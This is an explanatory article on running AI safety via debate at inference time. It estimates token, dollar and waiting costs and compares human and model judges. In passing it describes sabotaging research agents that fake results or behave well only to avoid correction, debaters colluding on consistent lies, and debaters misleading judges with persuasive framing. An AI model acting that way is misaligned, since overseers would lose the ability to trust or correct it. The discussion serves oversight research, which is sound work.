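# The cost and competitiveness of running AI debate at inference time

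## Two times at which a debate can be run

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two models argue over an answer in front of a judge, usually a person or a model weaker than the debaters, and the judge decides which has won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the study of how AI systems' own abilities can help people supervise them. Developers commonly train a chatbot by having people rate its answers, but that stops working once the raters can no longer tell a good answer from a plausible bad one. Debate helps the rater by adding a second model that has an incentive to point out what is wrong with an answer.

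A developer can run debates while training a model or at inference time, which is each time the finished model answers a query. Debate costs more than using a single model because two models have to read and write, and a person or an AI system has to judge them. The two options differ greatly in cost and also provide different protection.

### The debate game

The simplest version of the game has five steps:

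1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge also needs a rule for picking the winner. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding whichever debater said the most useful true thing. Their version doesn't assign sides, so neither debater has to defend something it believes is false. Many later experiments do assign sides.

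Their example is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who heard nothing more would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge's certainty is a poor signal for when to stop. After two statements the judge may be sure of Bali, having forgotten about passports, and after three may be sure of Alaska, not knowing about the expedited service.

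If Alice had switched to Hawaii in her second turn, she should have lost, because she had already committed to Alaska and Bali was a sufficient reply to that answer. This would seem unfair in ordinary conversation, but it keeps debates short, and longer debates cost more to run. The full case for an answer is a tree of every point, counterpoint and reply. A debate follows one path through that tree, and the path counts as evidence because two strong opponents chose it, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which opening moves were good.

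Irving and colleagues make the point precisely with an analogy from complexity theory. They replace the judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. A judge working alone computes *H*(*q*) for a question *q*, which covers the class of problems called P. A judge who checks an answer *x* supplied by one model covers NP, where the test is whether there is an *x* for which *H*(*q*, *x*) holds. With an opponent, the test becomes whether there is an *x* such that, for every reply *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) holds. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The judge's work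 stays small throughout, but the theorem allows the debaters unlimited computing power. Later theory on "doubly-efficient" debate tries to close this gap.

Debate helps only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie" with real judges, which is the central claim of Irving and colleagues. They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and a developer can hope to train a model towards that strategy by having it debate copies of itself.

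### During training, or after it

The original proposal uses debate to train a model, with the judge's verdicts as rewards. Over many debates, the model learns to open with answers it can defend. Alice, for example, says Alaska only if she expects to be able to defend it against Bob's objections. Once she has learned this, there is little need for Bob to respond. At test time, Irving and colleagues wrote, "it suffices to stop after step 2", when the answers have been stated but no debate has been run, though they added that agents could simulate debates to strengthen their answers. They applied the same reasoning to systems that act in the world, such as robots, which would need one debate per action in training and none afterwards.

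Hubinger (2020) read the proposal the same way in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. In his reading, if honest and helpful strategies win debates, a developer gets aligned answers in deployment by asking for the first debater's position. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) is a current example. They trained one model to play both a generator, which solves a mathematics problem, and a critic, which attacks the solution before a weaker judge. They measured success mainly by the accuracy of the generator's first solution.

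Stopping after the answers, without running the debate, is safe only if training has reached honest play, or something near it, and the model keeps behaving that way when the questions change. Irving and colleagues did not claim that debate ensures the second condition; they expected developers to need other methods for robustness to new situations.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, including Irving, build their scheme around that second condition in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The agent could drift as its tasks come to differ from those in training, or it may have behaved well in training only to avoid correction, so the debates continue after deployment.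 Every answer and action is debated, on a question such as whether this is the right next step, and the company retrains the model on the verdicts every *k* steps. A "checker" version of the model debates the finished research paper *n* times, and the company uses the paper only if it is judged true in all *n* debates.

A debate whose verdict is used for later retraining can run after the answer has gone out, so it uses computing power but need not keep anyone waiting. A debate that decides whether the paper leaves the datacentre must finish before the paper can be released, which adds a delay. Retraining alone is enough only where a few errors do little harm. In the sketch's terms, if any single decision can lose at most ρ, then the loss before the next retraining is at most ρ*k*, which must be small compared with everything at stake.

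A developer therefore has three options. It can run a debate on every query. Each query then costs some multiple (the cost multiple) of the direct answer, which is the answer one model gives with no debate, and a judge is needed for as long as the system is in use. It can instead debate only selected queries, using a rule or classifier, called a gate, to pick those that justify the cost. The forum post *can the safety tax be highly concentrated* gives an example in which a hundredfold cost on 0.1% of actions adds about 10% to the total. Or it can run debates in training and then let the model answer alone. This spreads a one-time cost over all later queries (amortization), but nobody checks any particular answer.

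Researchers still mostly describe debate as something to run during training. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), an experimental one, both present debate as a source of better training signals. Even experiments that involve no training are often meant to inform it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made about five million model calls to measure how accurately weak judges decide after reading debates, and they offered the results as a proxy for debate's value in training. They did not examine whether answers produced this way should be served to users.

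### Debate for oversight and debate among peers

"Debate" also refers to a separate body of work, multi-agent debate, which anyone looking for cost figures will find first. To reach a more accurate answer, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own over a few rounds and typically choose a final answer by vote. The models are peers, usually with no assigned opposition and no weaker judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, distinguish this round-robin discussion from the judged debate they study, and Kenton and Siegel's team likewise distinguish debate for oversight from debate for improving answers.

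The two differ most in what agreement means. A debate among peers is finished when they converge on one answer. In debate for oversight, the designer has to allow for debaters that would deceive the judge if that were rewarded, so the failure to worry about is two deceptive debaters agreeing. Irving and colleagues kept the game zero-sum because, if both agents could earn a reward for seeming honest together, they could collude on a consistent pair of lies.

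The boundary is not sharp. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) covers a competitive variant in which debaters misled a judge with overconfident rhetoric. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) describes a safety method that keeps two agents running at inference time, one giving feedback to the other, but the two collaborate.

Most published figures on the cost of debate are for the peer version, and their baselines can differ. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that peer debate costs 2.1 to 3.4 times as much as a model correcting its own work alone. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) gives a similar range, 2.3 to 4.1 times, but compares debate with sampling one model nine times. If nine samples cost nine times as much as one, that study's average of about 3.4 corresponds to roughly thirty times the cost of a direct answer.

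These figures also exclude the cost of a separate, weaker judge. They come from small models rereading one another's growing transcripts, whereas a debate for oversight might consist of one answer, one short critique and a verdict. That could well be cheaper than a round-robin among several peers, but it could cost far more if the judge is a paid human expert.

### Tokens, taxes and competitiveness

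Language models read and write text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. Companies that sell access to models usually charge one price per input token (what the model reads) and a higher price per output token (what it writes). The price of a query is then the number of input tokens times the input price, plus the number of output tokens times the output price.

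Debates use a lot of input tokens because every participant has to read what the others have written. In one configuration in *The Cost of Consensus*, peer debate took 15,089 input tokens and 2,312 output tokens per problem, so 87% of the tokens were input. If an output token cost five times as much as an input token (a ratio assumed for illustration), input would account for only 57% of the cost. Studies often report token counts, which can therefore overstate how many times more expensive a debate is than another method.

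The wider literature calls such costs an alignment tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who credited the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The *Alignment Tax* entry on the forum LessWrong defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, relative to building an unaligned alternative. That cost includes developers' time, computing power and lost performance as well as money.

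In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, alignment researcher Jan Leike describes a performance tax (ability lost through alignment), a development tax (the effort and expense of aligning the model) and a time-to-deployment tax (the delay before release). He measures the performance tax by the extra inference-time compute the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If a model always produces two answers and keeps the better one, the tax is 100%. Leike gives 40% for a model that produces four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but the unaligned model would also produce one answer, so by his own convention the figure should be 30%. By the same convention, running a debate on every query with a cost multiple of *m* is a tax of (*m* − 1) × 100%. Using debate in training mostly adds to the development and time-to-deployment taxes.

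Hubinger considers two kinds of competitiveness when asking whether a developer could realistically adopt a safety proposal. A proposal is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could carry out the training without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. His definitions leave unclear which kind covers the cost of running the system. It is reasonable to count price and delay against performance competitiveness, because a system whose answers arrive late or cost ten times a rival's will lose many of those jobs. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* instead lists cost separately, beside performance and date.

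On that reading, running a debate on every query makes each answer more expensive but need not change the training run, while using debate in training adds to the expense of training but not of each answer. Irving and colleagues worried, however, that a model may need extra capacity to play the debate game, beyond what it needs to know the answer. A debate-trained model would then be weaker than a rival of the same size, and developers would be less likely to use it. They also saw reasons for hope, including that looking for counterarguments to one's own position is a good way to think, and that a strong enough model might do it unprompted.

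## What one debate costs in tokens, money and waiting time

A language model retains nothing between calls. Each time a debater takes a turn, the software running the debate has to send it the question, both answers and every earlier statement, and the provider charges for all of this as input. A developer can calculate the cost multiple before running a debate from a few text lengths and the prices of input and output tokens.

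### How the tokens add up

Suppose two debaters each write an answer and then take *T* turns between them, after which a judge reads everything and writes a verdict. Call the length of the prompt *P*, of each answer *A*, of each turn *L* and of the verdict *J*, all in tokens. Then:

- output tokens = 2*A* + *TL* + *J*
- input tokens = 2*P* + *T*(*P* + 2*A*) + *LT*(*T* − 1)/2 + (*P* + 2*A* + *TL*)

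The output is everything the debaters and the judge write, and it grows linearly with the number of turns. The input has four parts. Both debaters read the prompt before answering, which adds 2*P*. Each turn then requires reading the prompt and both answers again. Each turn also requires reading all the earlier turns, which adds up to *LT*(*T* − 1)/2 and makes the input grow with the square of the number of turns. The last bracket is what the judge reads.

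In a short debate, the part of the token count that grows with the square of the number of turns is fairly small. With a 2,000-token prompt, two 1,000-token answers and 500-token turns, a six-turn debate uses 24,000 input tokens to reread the prompt and answers and only 7,500 to reread earlier turns. The two amounts become equal at 17 turns.

A multi-agent debate can also grow by adding agents. If *n* agents all read one another's latest messages, each round involves *n*(*n* − 1) readings, which is 6 for three agents and 30 for six. The total number of readings therefore grows as the number of rounds times *n*². *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) gives the same scaling for debates of this kind. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) counts readings in nearly the same way, but each agent also rereads its own last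 message.

Agents that keep the whole debate history read more tokens than agents that see only the previous round. *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) derives a total of *K*²*LR*(*R* − 1)/2 tokens of history for *K* agents debating over *R* rounds with messages of *L* tokens. Three agents over five rounds would read the equivalent of 90 messages in total, compared with 36 if each saw only the previous round. A judged debate usually has two debaters, so its input grows mainly with the number of turns.

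In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, three agents debating for three rounds used 3.4 times as many total tokens as nine independent samples from the same model. Nearly all of the difference came from agents rereading what their peers wrote, since the debate generated only 1.06 times as many tokens.

### A worked example

This example assumes the lengths above, six turns (three per debater) and a 500-token verdict. It also assumes that every participant uses a model costing $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Prices vary widely between models and change often, so the ratio of output price to input price matters more here than the prices themselves.

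| Step | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Two opening answers | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Turn 1 | 4,000 | 500 |
| Turn 2 | 4,500 | 500 |
| Turn 3 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Turn 4 | 5,500 | 500 |
| Turn 5 | 6,000 | 500 |
| Turn 6 | 6,500 | 500 |
| Verdict | 7,000 | 500 |
| **Whole debate** | **42,500** | **5,500** |
| **Direct answer** | **2,000** | **1,000** |

The direct answer costs $0.028 ($0.008 for input and $0.020 for output). The debate costs $0.28 ($0.17 for input and $0.11 for output), or 10 times as much.

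The debate uses about 21 times as many input tokens as the direct answer and 5.5 times as many output tokens, which makes 16 times as many tokens overall. The increase in cost is smaller than that because most of the extra tokens are input, which is cheaper than output. If every model call is billed at the same input and output prices, the cost multiple falls between 5.5 and 21, and it moves towards 5.5 as input gets cheaper relative to output.

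Doubling the debate to twelve turns raises its cost to $0.55, nearly 20 times that of a direct answer. Using a cheaper judge model has much less effect. The verdict accounts for under four cents of the six-turn debate's 28 cents, so a judge model at a fifth of the price would only reduce the total to 8.9 times the cost of a direct answer. A paid human judge, however, could cost more than everything else combined. A single answer followed by a 200-token critique and a 100-token verdict would cost about 2.1 times as much as a direct answer.

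### Cached input and hidden reasoning

Providers often discount input that begins with the same text as something the model has recently processed, because they can store and reuse the intermediate results. Debates benefit because each turn adds a little text to the end of a transcript the model has already processed. If both debaters use the same model and the judge uses a different one, 27,000 of the 42,500 input tokens qualify. If this cached input costs a tenth of the usual price, the debate costs about $0.18, and the multiple falls from 10 to 6.5.

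The discount depends on how the developer lays out the transcript. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), each debater received a transcript with its own arguments first, so the two debaters could not share much of a cache. A developer who wanted the discount would give both debaters the same transcript and put the instructions about which side to argue at the end.

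Many current models write a long private chain of reasoning before they answer, and providers typically charge for it as output. The debaters in the experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues already had a private space for thinking, hidden from the opponent and the judge. Because nobody else reads this text, it adds output tokens but doesn't lengthen the transcript that the debaters and judge reread.

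How much it changes the multiple depends on who reasons and for how long. The lengths in the table are assumptions.

| Version of the worked example | Direct answer | Debate | Cost multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount, no hidden reasoning | $0.028 | $0.28 | 10 |
| Cached input at a tenth of the price | $0.028 | $0.18 | 6.5 |
| 2,000 hidden tokens before every answer, turn and verdict | $0.068 | $0.64 | 9.4 |
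| The same, with cached input | $0.068 | $0.54 | 8.0 |
| 2,000 hidden tokens before turns and verdict only | $0.028 | $0.56 | 20 |
| 10,000 hidden tokens before each answer, 1,000 before each turn and the verdict | $0.228 | $0.82 | 3.6 |

If every call, including the direct answer, uses the same amount of reasoning, the debate's cost more than doubles, but its ratio to the cost of a direct answer barely changes. With very long reasoning, that ratio would approach nine, the number of calls in the debate. The ratio is much higher when the debaters reason over every statement and the direct answer uses no reasoning, as in the fifth row.

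The last row is probably the most favourable realistic case for debate. If a model has to think for a long time to find an answer but only briefly to criticise one, most of the money goes on producing answers, and the multiple falls towards two because the debate starts with two answers. Debate ought to be most useful in this case, since its premise is that pointing out faults is easier than finding answers. But if the debaters have to redo the whole problem to argue about it, the multiple rises back towards nine.

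### How long the user waits

Suppose a model writes 80 tokens a second and each call takes one second to start. A 1,000-token direct answer takes 13.5 seconds. In the debate, the model can write the two opening answers at the same time, so they also take 13.5 seconds. Each 500-token turn takes 7.25 seconds, so the six turns take 43.5 seconds, and the verdict takes another 7.25. The whole debate lasts about 64 seconds.

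More generally, with a start-up time of *s* seconds and a speed of *v* tokens per second, the delay is:

- (*s* + *A*/*v*) + *T*(*s* + *L*/*v*) + (*s* + *J*/*v*)

The delay grows only linearly with the number of turns, as long as reading the transcript takes little time compared with writing. With very long transcripts, reading takes significant time, so each turn also takes longer to start.

Debaters can save time by speaking simultaneously. Each round then takes as long as one turn, which cuts the number of waits from six to three and the total time to 42.5 seconds. It also saves 1,500 input tokens, since neither debater reads the other's statement until the next round, but neither can reply to the other's final statement. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between simultaneous and sequential turns, which favours the faster version for live use. But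 their models had not been trained to debate, and trained debaters might make better use of a chance to reply.

Hidden reasoning makes the wait much longer. With 2,000 hidden tokens before each answer, turn and verdict, the direct answer takes 38.5 seconds, the simultaneous debate takes 2 minutes 48 seconds, and the turn-by-turn debate takes almost four and a half minutes. With long reasoning before the answers and short reasoning afterwards, the direct answer takes about 2 minutes 20 seconds and the turn-by-turn debate takes twice as long.

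The best published timings come from *MADIAVE* (Huang and Caragea, 2025), which tested debate on identifying the attributes of products on shopping sites from a photograph and a title. Two copies of a model answered separately, then reconsidered after reading each other's reasoning. This one round of debate raised GPT-4o's time from 3.72 to 7.95 seconds and that of o1, a reasoning model, from 8.73 to 19.21 seconds. Across six models, debate multiplied the time by 1.78 to 2.62, while the reported token counts rose by only 12 to 24%. The time should roughly double, as it did here, because debate adds a second call of similar length that cannot start until the first has finished. These debates had no judge, which would have added another call.

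Independent samples avoid most of this waiting because they can all run at once. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, debate took 1.6 times as long as nine samples run together, even though the two methods generated almost the same number of tokens.

### Showing the answer before the verdict

The gap between 13.5 and 64 seconds understates the difference a user would notice, because chat services normally display an answer as the model writes it. Without hidden reasoning, the first words of a direct answer would appear after about one second, and the rest would arrive at 80 tokens a second, faster than anyone could read. If the debated answer can't be shown until the verdict, the user would see nothing for over a minute.

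A service that wants the verdict to block bad answers must wait for the verdict before showing any of the answer, because it cannot take back what a user has already read. Showing only the first half would not solve the problem, since the judge might reject the answer for something in that half. The service could show a progress message, but showing the debate would reveal what the answer says.

Running the debate after the user has received the answer removes the wait but limits what the debate can do. It can support a correction, which may help if the user is still reading but is unlikely to if they have already sent the email or run the code. If the answer contained dangerous information, a late warning can't take it back. A late verdict is still useful for finding faults and retraining the model, as in the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues.

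A middle course is possible when reading an answer is harmless but acting on it may not be. A coding tool could display a proposed change immediately but wait for the verdict before applying it. The debate would then run while the programmer read the code, so part of the delay would overlap with time the programmer would spend anyway. This works less well when the user is another program that acts on answers immediately.

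### One debate per action

Both costs are larger for an agent, a system that carries out a task through a series of actions. Irving and colleagues proposed one debate per action, but only for training. A developer who also ran the debates in deployment would have to pay for them on every task.

Suppose an agent starts with a 2,000-token prompt and takes 50 actions. It writes 1,000 tokens to choose each action and gets 500 tokens back from its tools, so its history grows by 1,500 tokens per action. By the last action, it is reading 75,500 tokens. At the prices above and without any discount for cached input, the task costs $8.75 with no debates and about $80 with a six-turn debate before each action. Debate therefore multiplies the cost by about 9.2, which is close to the multiple for a single query, but the dollar amount is much larger.

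The cost grows faster than the number of actions, because every participant in every debate reads the agent's growing history. An agent that took 100 actions in the same way would cost $32.50 without debates and $295 with them. These figures also assume that the software discards each debate once the judge has decided. If it left the losing answers, statements and verdicts in the history, the 50-action task would cost about $279.

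Caching makes the bill far smaller because most of the history is the same from one action to the next. If previously processed text costs a tenth of the normal price, and the judge model also has a cache, the 50-action task costs about $2 without debates and $15.50 with them. Debates still make the task 7.6 times as expensive.

Waiting may be the greater obstacle. Excluding the time the tools take, 50 actions need about 11 minutes without debates, 54 minutes with turn-by-turn debates and 35 minutes with simultaneous ones. The developer cannot run all the debates in parallel, because the agent needs the result of one action before proposing the next. The developer could let the agent continue before the verdict and undo the work if the action is rejected, but only where the actions are reversible. A rejected action also adds time and expense, because the agent has to propose another and the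 debaters have to argue about that one too.

Nobody is waiting for the results of some of these tasks, and an agent that works overnight could take the extra 43 minutes without causing a problem. The added cost is harder to avoid, which is one reason to debate only selected actions.

### What published debates have used

Published debates are generally much shorter than the worked example. *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) compares the total input and output tokens used by a single model reasoning step by step with those used by a debate in which one agent argues for an answer, another argues against it and a moderator oversees them. This format resembles a judged debate more than a peer discussion does. Yoa and colleagues measured a more typical peer debate, with three agents, two rounds and a majority vote. The table shows average tokens per question, and the figures from Yoa and colleagues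 are for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Study and question set | Single model | Debate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, medical questions (MEDQA) | 653 | 4,034 | 6.2 |
| Fan and colleagues, general knowledge (MMLU) | 764 | 3,348 | 4.4 |
| Fan and colleagues, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 618 | 3,446 | 5.6 |
| Fan and colleagues, questions about images (VQA-v2) | 2,245 | 8,796 | 3.9 |
| Yoa and colleagues, school mathematics (GSM-Symbolic) | 400 | 5,600 | 14 |
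| Yoa and colleagues, competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 700 | 11,800 | 17 |
| Yoa and colleagues, hardest competition problems | 1,000 | 20,300 | 20 |

Fan and colleagues say debate uses three to five times as many tokens as a single model, but their own counts over six question sets range from 3.9 to 6.2 times. The image questions use the most tokens but have some of the lowest ratios, because a single model also has to process the image and so already uses many tokens.

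The higher ratios from Yoa and colleagues are harder to interpret. Their formal definition of cost counts only the tokens that models generate. If three agents each answered two or three times at the single model's usual length of 700 tokens, they would generate 4,200 to 6,300 tokens on MATH-500, but the reported total is 11,800. Either the agents wrote longer messages when debating or the reported totals include some of what they read. If most of the excess is input, debate would cost less than 17 times as much money as using the single model.

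Some experiments keep debates very short. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) uses almost the same structure as the worked example, with two agents speaking in each of three rounds and a moderator giving a verdict. It limits the seven calls to a combined 960 generated tokens. Each agent gets 192 tokens for an opening statement, 128 for a rebuttal and 64 for a closing. The limit does not count input tokens. If each speaker used its full allowance and read all the earlier statements, the transcript would add 3,200 input tokens across the seven calls, and each call would also include the question. A single model given the same 960-token limit would read the question once.

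Long debates run into a different limit. A model can only process a certain amount of text at once, its context window, and the transcript uses up that space. The five-round debate that Wu and colleagues ran with three agents reached about 59,000 tokens per question, which by their formula means messages of roughly 660 tokens. It exceeded the window of the model they used, so they had to measure accuracy on a truncated history. (Their proposed remedy is to turn the transcript into images, which take fewer tokens.)

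Even a debate that fits in the context window may leave the debaters less room to reason. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) treats reading and thinking as sharing one token budget. If the window holds *W* tokens, the question takes *q*, the fixed instructions *c*, and each peer's message *m*, then an agent in a group of *n* has *W* − *q* − *c* − (*n* − 1)*m* tokens left for its own reasoning. Adding an agent has almost no effect while there is space to spare, but after that it starts to displace useful reasoning. Limited space can also distort experiments. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, some transcripts silently overflowed the available space. Debate trailed independent sampling by 1.8 points before this was corrected, and tied with it afterward.

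### Several drafts of every statement

Some of the best-known experiments on debate for oversight used far more tokens than their transcripts contain. Khan and colleagues limited debaters to 150 words per statement, so a three-round debate came to at most 900 words. But their strongest debaters used best-of-16 sampling, in which the model wrote 16 versions of each statement and a second model, standing in for the judge, picked the most persuasive. With two debaters speaking three times each, the model wrote 96 statements, of which the judge saw six. The team also discarded statements outside the permitted length and had the AI judge decide each debate twice, once with the debaters' positions swapped, because it tended to favour one position.

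The debaters also read far more than the judge. They argued about short stories with a median length of around 7,000 tokens, which the judge could see only through quotations. Reading the story once for each statement takes 42,000 tokens per debate. If the provider charged for reading it separately for each of the 96 drafts, the total would be 672,000. The judge read 900 words, or about 1,200 tokens.

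In the worked example, best-of-4 sampling would raise the debate's cost from $0.28 to about $0.63, or 23 times the baseline. Best-of-16 would raise it to about $1.50, or 54 times the baseline. Both estimates assume that the model reads the transcript once for all drafts of a statement, and that one more call reads the drafts and chooses one. Because the model can write the drafts in parallel, sampling would add only perhaps six or seven seconds to the whole debate.

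A deployed system probably would not need this. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo became no more persuasive beyond 16 drafts, though they also changed a sampling setting at 32, which may have hidden a gain. Kenton and colleagues used four drafts in their main experiments and found no substantial loss in judge accuracy with only one. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference either, and judging each debate in both orders, which doubles the cost of judging, did not improve average accuracy.

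Picking the most persuasive of several drafts also let both teams approximate what a model might say after training to win debates. A developer that had done this training could hope to get a comparable statement from one draft.

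## Who judges the debate once the system is in use

A developer that runs a debate on every live query needs a verdict on each one. The worked example above used a model as the judge, at under four cents per verdict. A human judge costs far more and takes far longer. The developer can also skip the judge and rely on one model to object to the other's answer.

### A person for every query

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the best evidence that people can judge debates well. Judges answered hard comprehension questions about science fiction stories they had not read. In each debate, two human debaters had read the story and could quote short passages from it. Most of the debaters came from a university debate team. Across 154 debates, the judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy, where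 a single expert argues for one answer and is assigned the wrong one half the time.

However, those debaters were people, and a deployed system would use models. When GPT-4 argued instead, judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies, which is not a detectable difference. GPT-4 argued poorly by current standards. It quoted the story much less than the human debaters did and often repeated quotations.

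The sessions averaged about 1,000 words. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), another study with human judges, excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute, and at that speed 1,000 words take two and a half minutes. Judging takes longer than reading, because the judges in the study by Michael and colleagues also wrote questions and comments to the debaters between rounds.

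In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), judges spent about 11 minutes on each three-round debate. Khan and colleagues used over a thousand hours of judges' time. The ten human experiments they list produced 4,314 judgements, or about 14 minutes per judgement if those experiments account for all the hours. Participants in the study of cognitive biases had 15 minutes, including a practice round and a questionnaire, and earned $4.50, or $18 an hour. Rahman's team paid about $16 an hour while selecting its judges.

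At $16 an hour, an 11-minute verdict costs $2.93. That is probably too low for the debate in the worked example, where the judge reads 7,000 tokens, or about 5,250 words. At 250 words a minute, that takes 21 minutes. The table adds the cost of these verdicts to the $0.24 for the rest of the debate. The specialist's pay is an assumption.

| Judge | Time | Cost of verdict | Cost of whole debate | Cost multiple |
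|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, as in the worked example | 7 seconds | $0.04 | $0.28 | 10 |
| Online worker at $16 an hour | 11 minutes | $2.93 | $3.18 | 113 |
| Online worker at $16 an hour | 21 minutes | $5.60 | $5.84 | 209 |
| Specialist at $100 an hour | 21 minutes | $35.00 | $35.24 | 1,259 |

With a human judge, token prices have little effect on the total cost. If the debaters were free, the cost in the second row would fall only from $3.18 to $2.93. A service with a million queries a day would need about 183,000 hours of judging a day, or about 23,000 people working eight-hour shifts. These judges would also be reading users' private queries.

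Hurrying the judges would reduce the cost but also make them less accurate. Michael and colleagues let judges decide when to stop and deducted a small amount from their score for each extra round. A quarter of the wrong verdicts in debates came after a single round, before either side could answer the other's opening. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and stopped immediately, so nobody could respond to the new reasoning. The researchers suggest requiring an extra round in both situations, which would take more time. They also found that judges differed widely in skill, with the better half all at least 90% accurate. A developer could hire only judges that accurate, but would probably have to pay them more.

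The person who asked the question could be the judge instead. The user wouldn't need to be paid and knows things that a hired judge would not. Michael and colleagues seem to have had the user in mind too, since they point out that in deployment the right reading of an ambiguous question depends on the judge's situation and reasons for asking. They add that debaters might talk such a judge into a framing of the question that works against the judge's interests. Most users would also be unwilling to read 1,000 words of argument to get a 750-word answer. And a user cannot be the judge when the debate is meant to keep a dangerous answer from that user.

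### How little a judge needs to read in theory

Human judging would be much cheaper if the judge could decide correctly after reading a tiny part of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how small that part can be. They define the Debate Query Complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits, counting both the input and the transcript, that a judge must inspect to decide it correctly. The definition assumes the best possible debate rules and an honest debater that plays perfectly.

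Their main technique is cross-examination. Suppose a circuit of *s* gates can compute the answer, where each gate turns two bits into one. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob either accepts this or names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads the number of the gate that Bob named, which takes log₂ *s* bits.
4. The judge reads three more bits, the gate's two inputs and its output, and checks whether they fit.

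If Alice's final answer is wrong, she must have made an error at some gate, and Bob can point to it. He has nothing to point to if her work is correct. The judge therefore never needs more than log₂ *s* + 3 bits for a circuit with *s* gates, which is 23 bits for about a million gates and 33 for a billion.

The more general result applies the same technique to the judge's own work. Alice writes out every step the judge would have taken in an ordinary debate, and Bob points to a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any question debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the length adds a fixed number of bits. This is close to the best possible, since a judge needs at least log₂ *n* bits whenever the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input.

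A thousand words of ordinary text contain roughly 48,000 bits, while 23 bits amount to fewer than three letters. This difference does not mean that judging could become thousands of times faster.

A judge can check a logic gate by looking up one row in a four-row table, but checking a step in an ordinary argument can require understanding much of its context. If Bob objects to the sentence "this clause doesn't cover flood damage", the judge may have to read the contract's definitions and two other clauses to decide whether he is right.

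Letting the judge ignore everything Bob didn't mention also assumes that Bob would have found any error that mattered. Perfect debaters would, but real ones miss things. In 46% of the wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. A judge who reads only the disputed step can't notice this kind of omission.

Finally, a person needs time to open the task and understand the question, however little of the transcript they read. Two minutes at $16 an hour costs $0.53, already 19 times the cost of the direct answer. The debaters' work also grows, because Alice has to write out every step of the computation. The theorem does establish that harder questions need not require much more reading by the judge, but experiments with people are needed to measure how many minutes that reading takes.

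### A model as judge

A model can give a verdict in seconds for a few cents, so almost any developer who runs a debate on every query would use a model as the judge. The question is whether debates help such a judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues compared people and models on the same material in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. One pair was about whether the United States in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights or only funded research into them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for each statement, with three turns of at most 100 words. Each judge chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. The researchers balanced the human sample so that about half the people began with a false belief about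 the general topic.

The full study used 507 people across five conditions. Of these, 92 judged a debate alone and then answered the same question again. The table shows their results and those of several models that were not told what to believe.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
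| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
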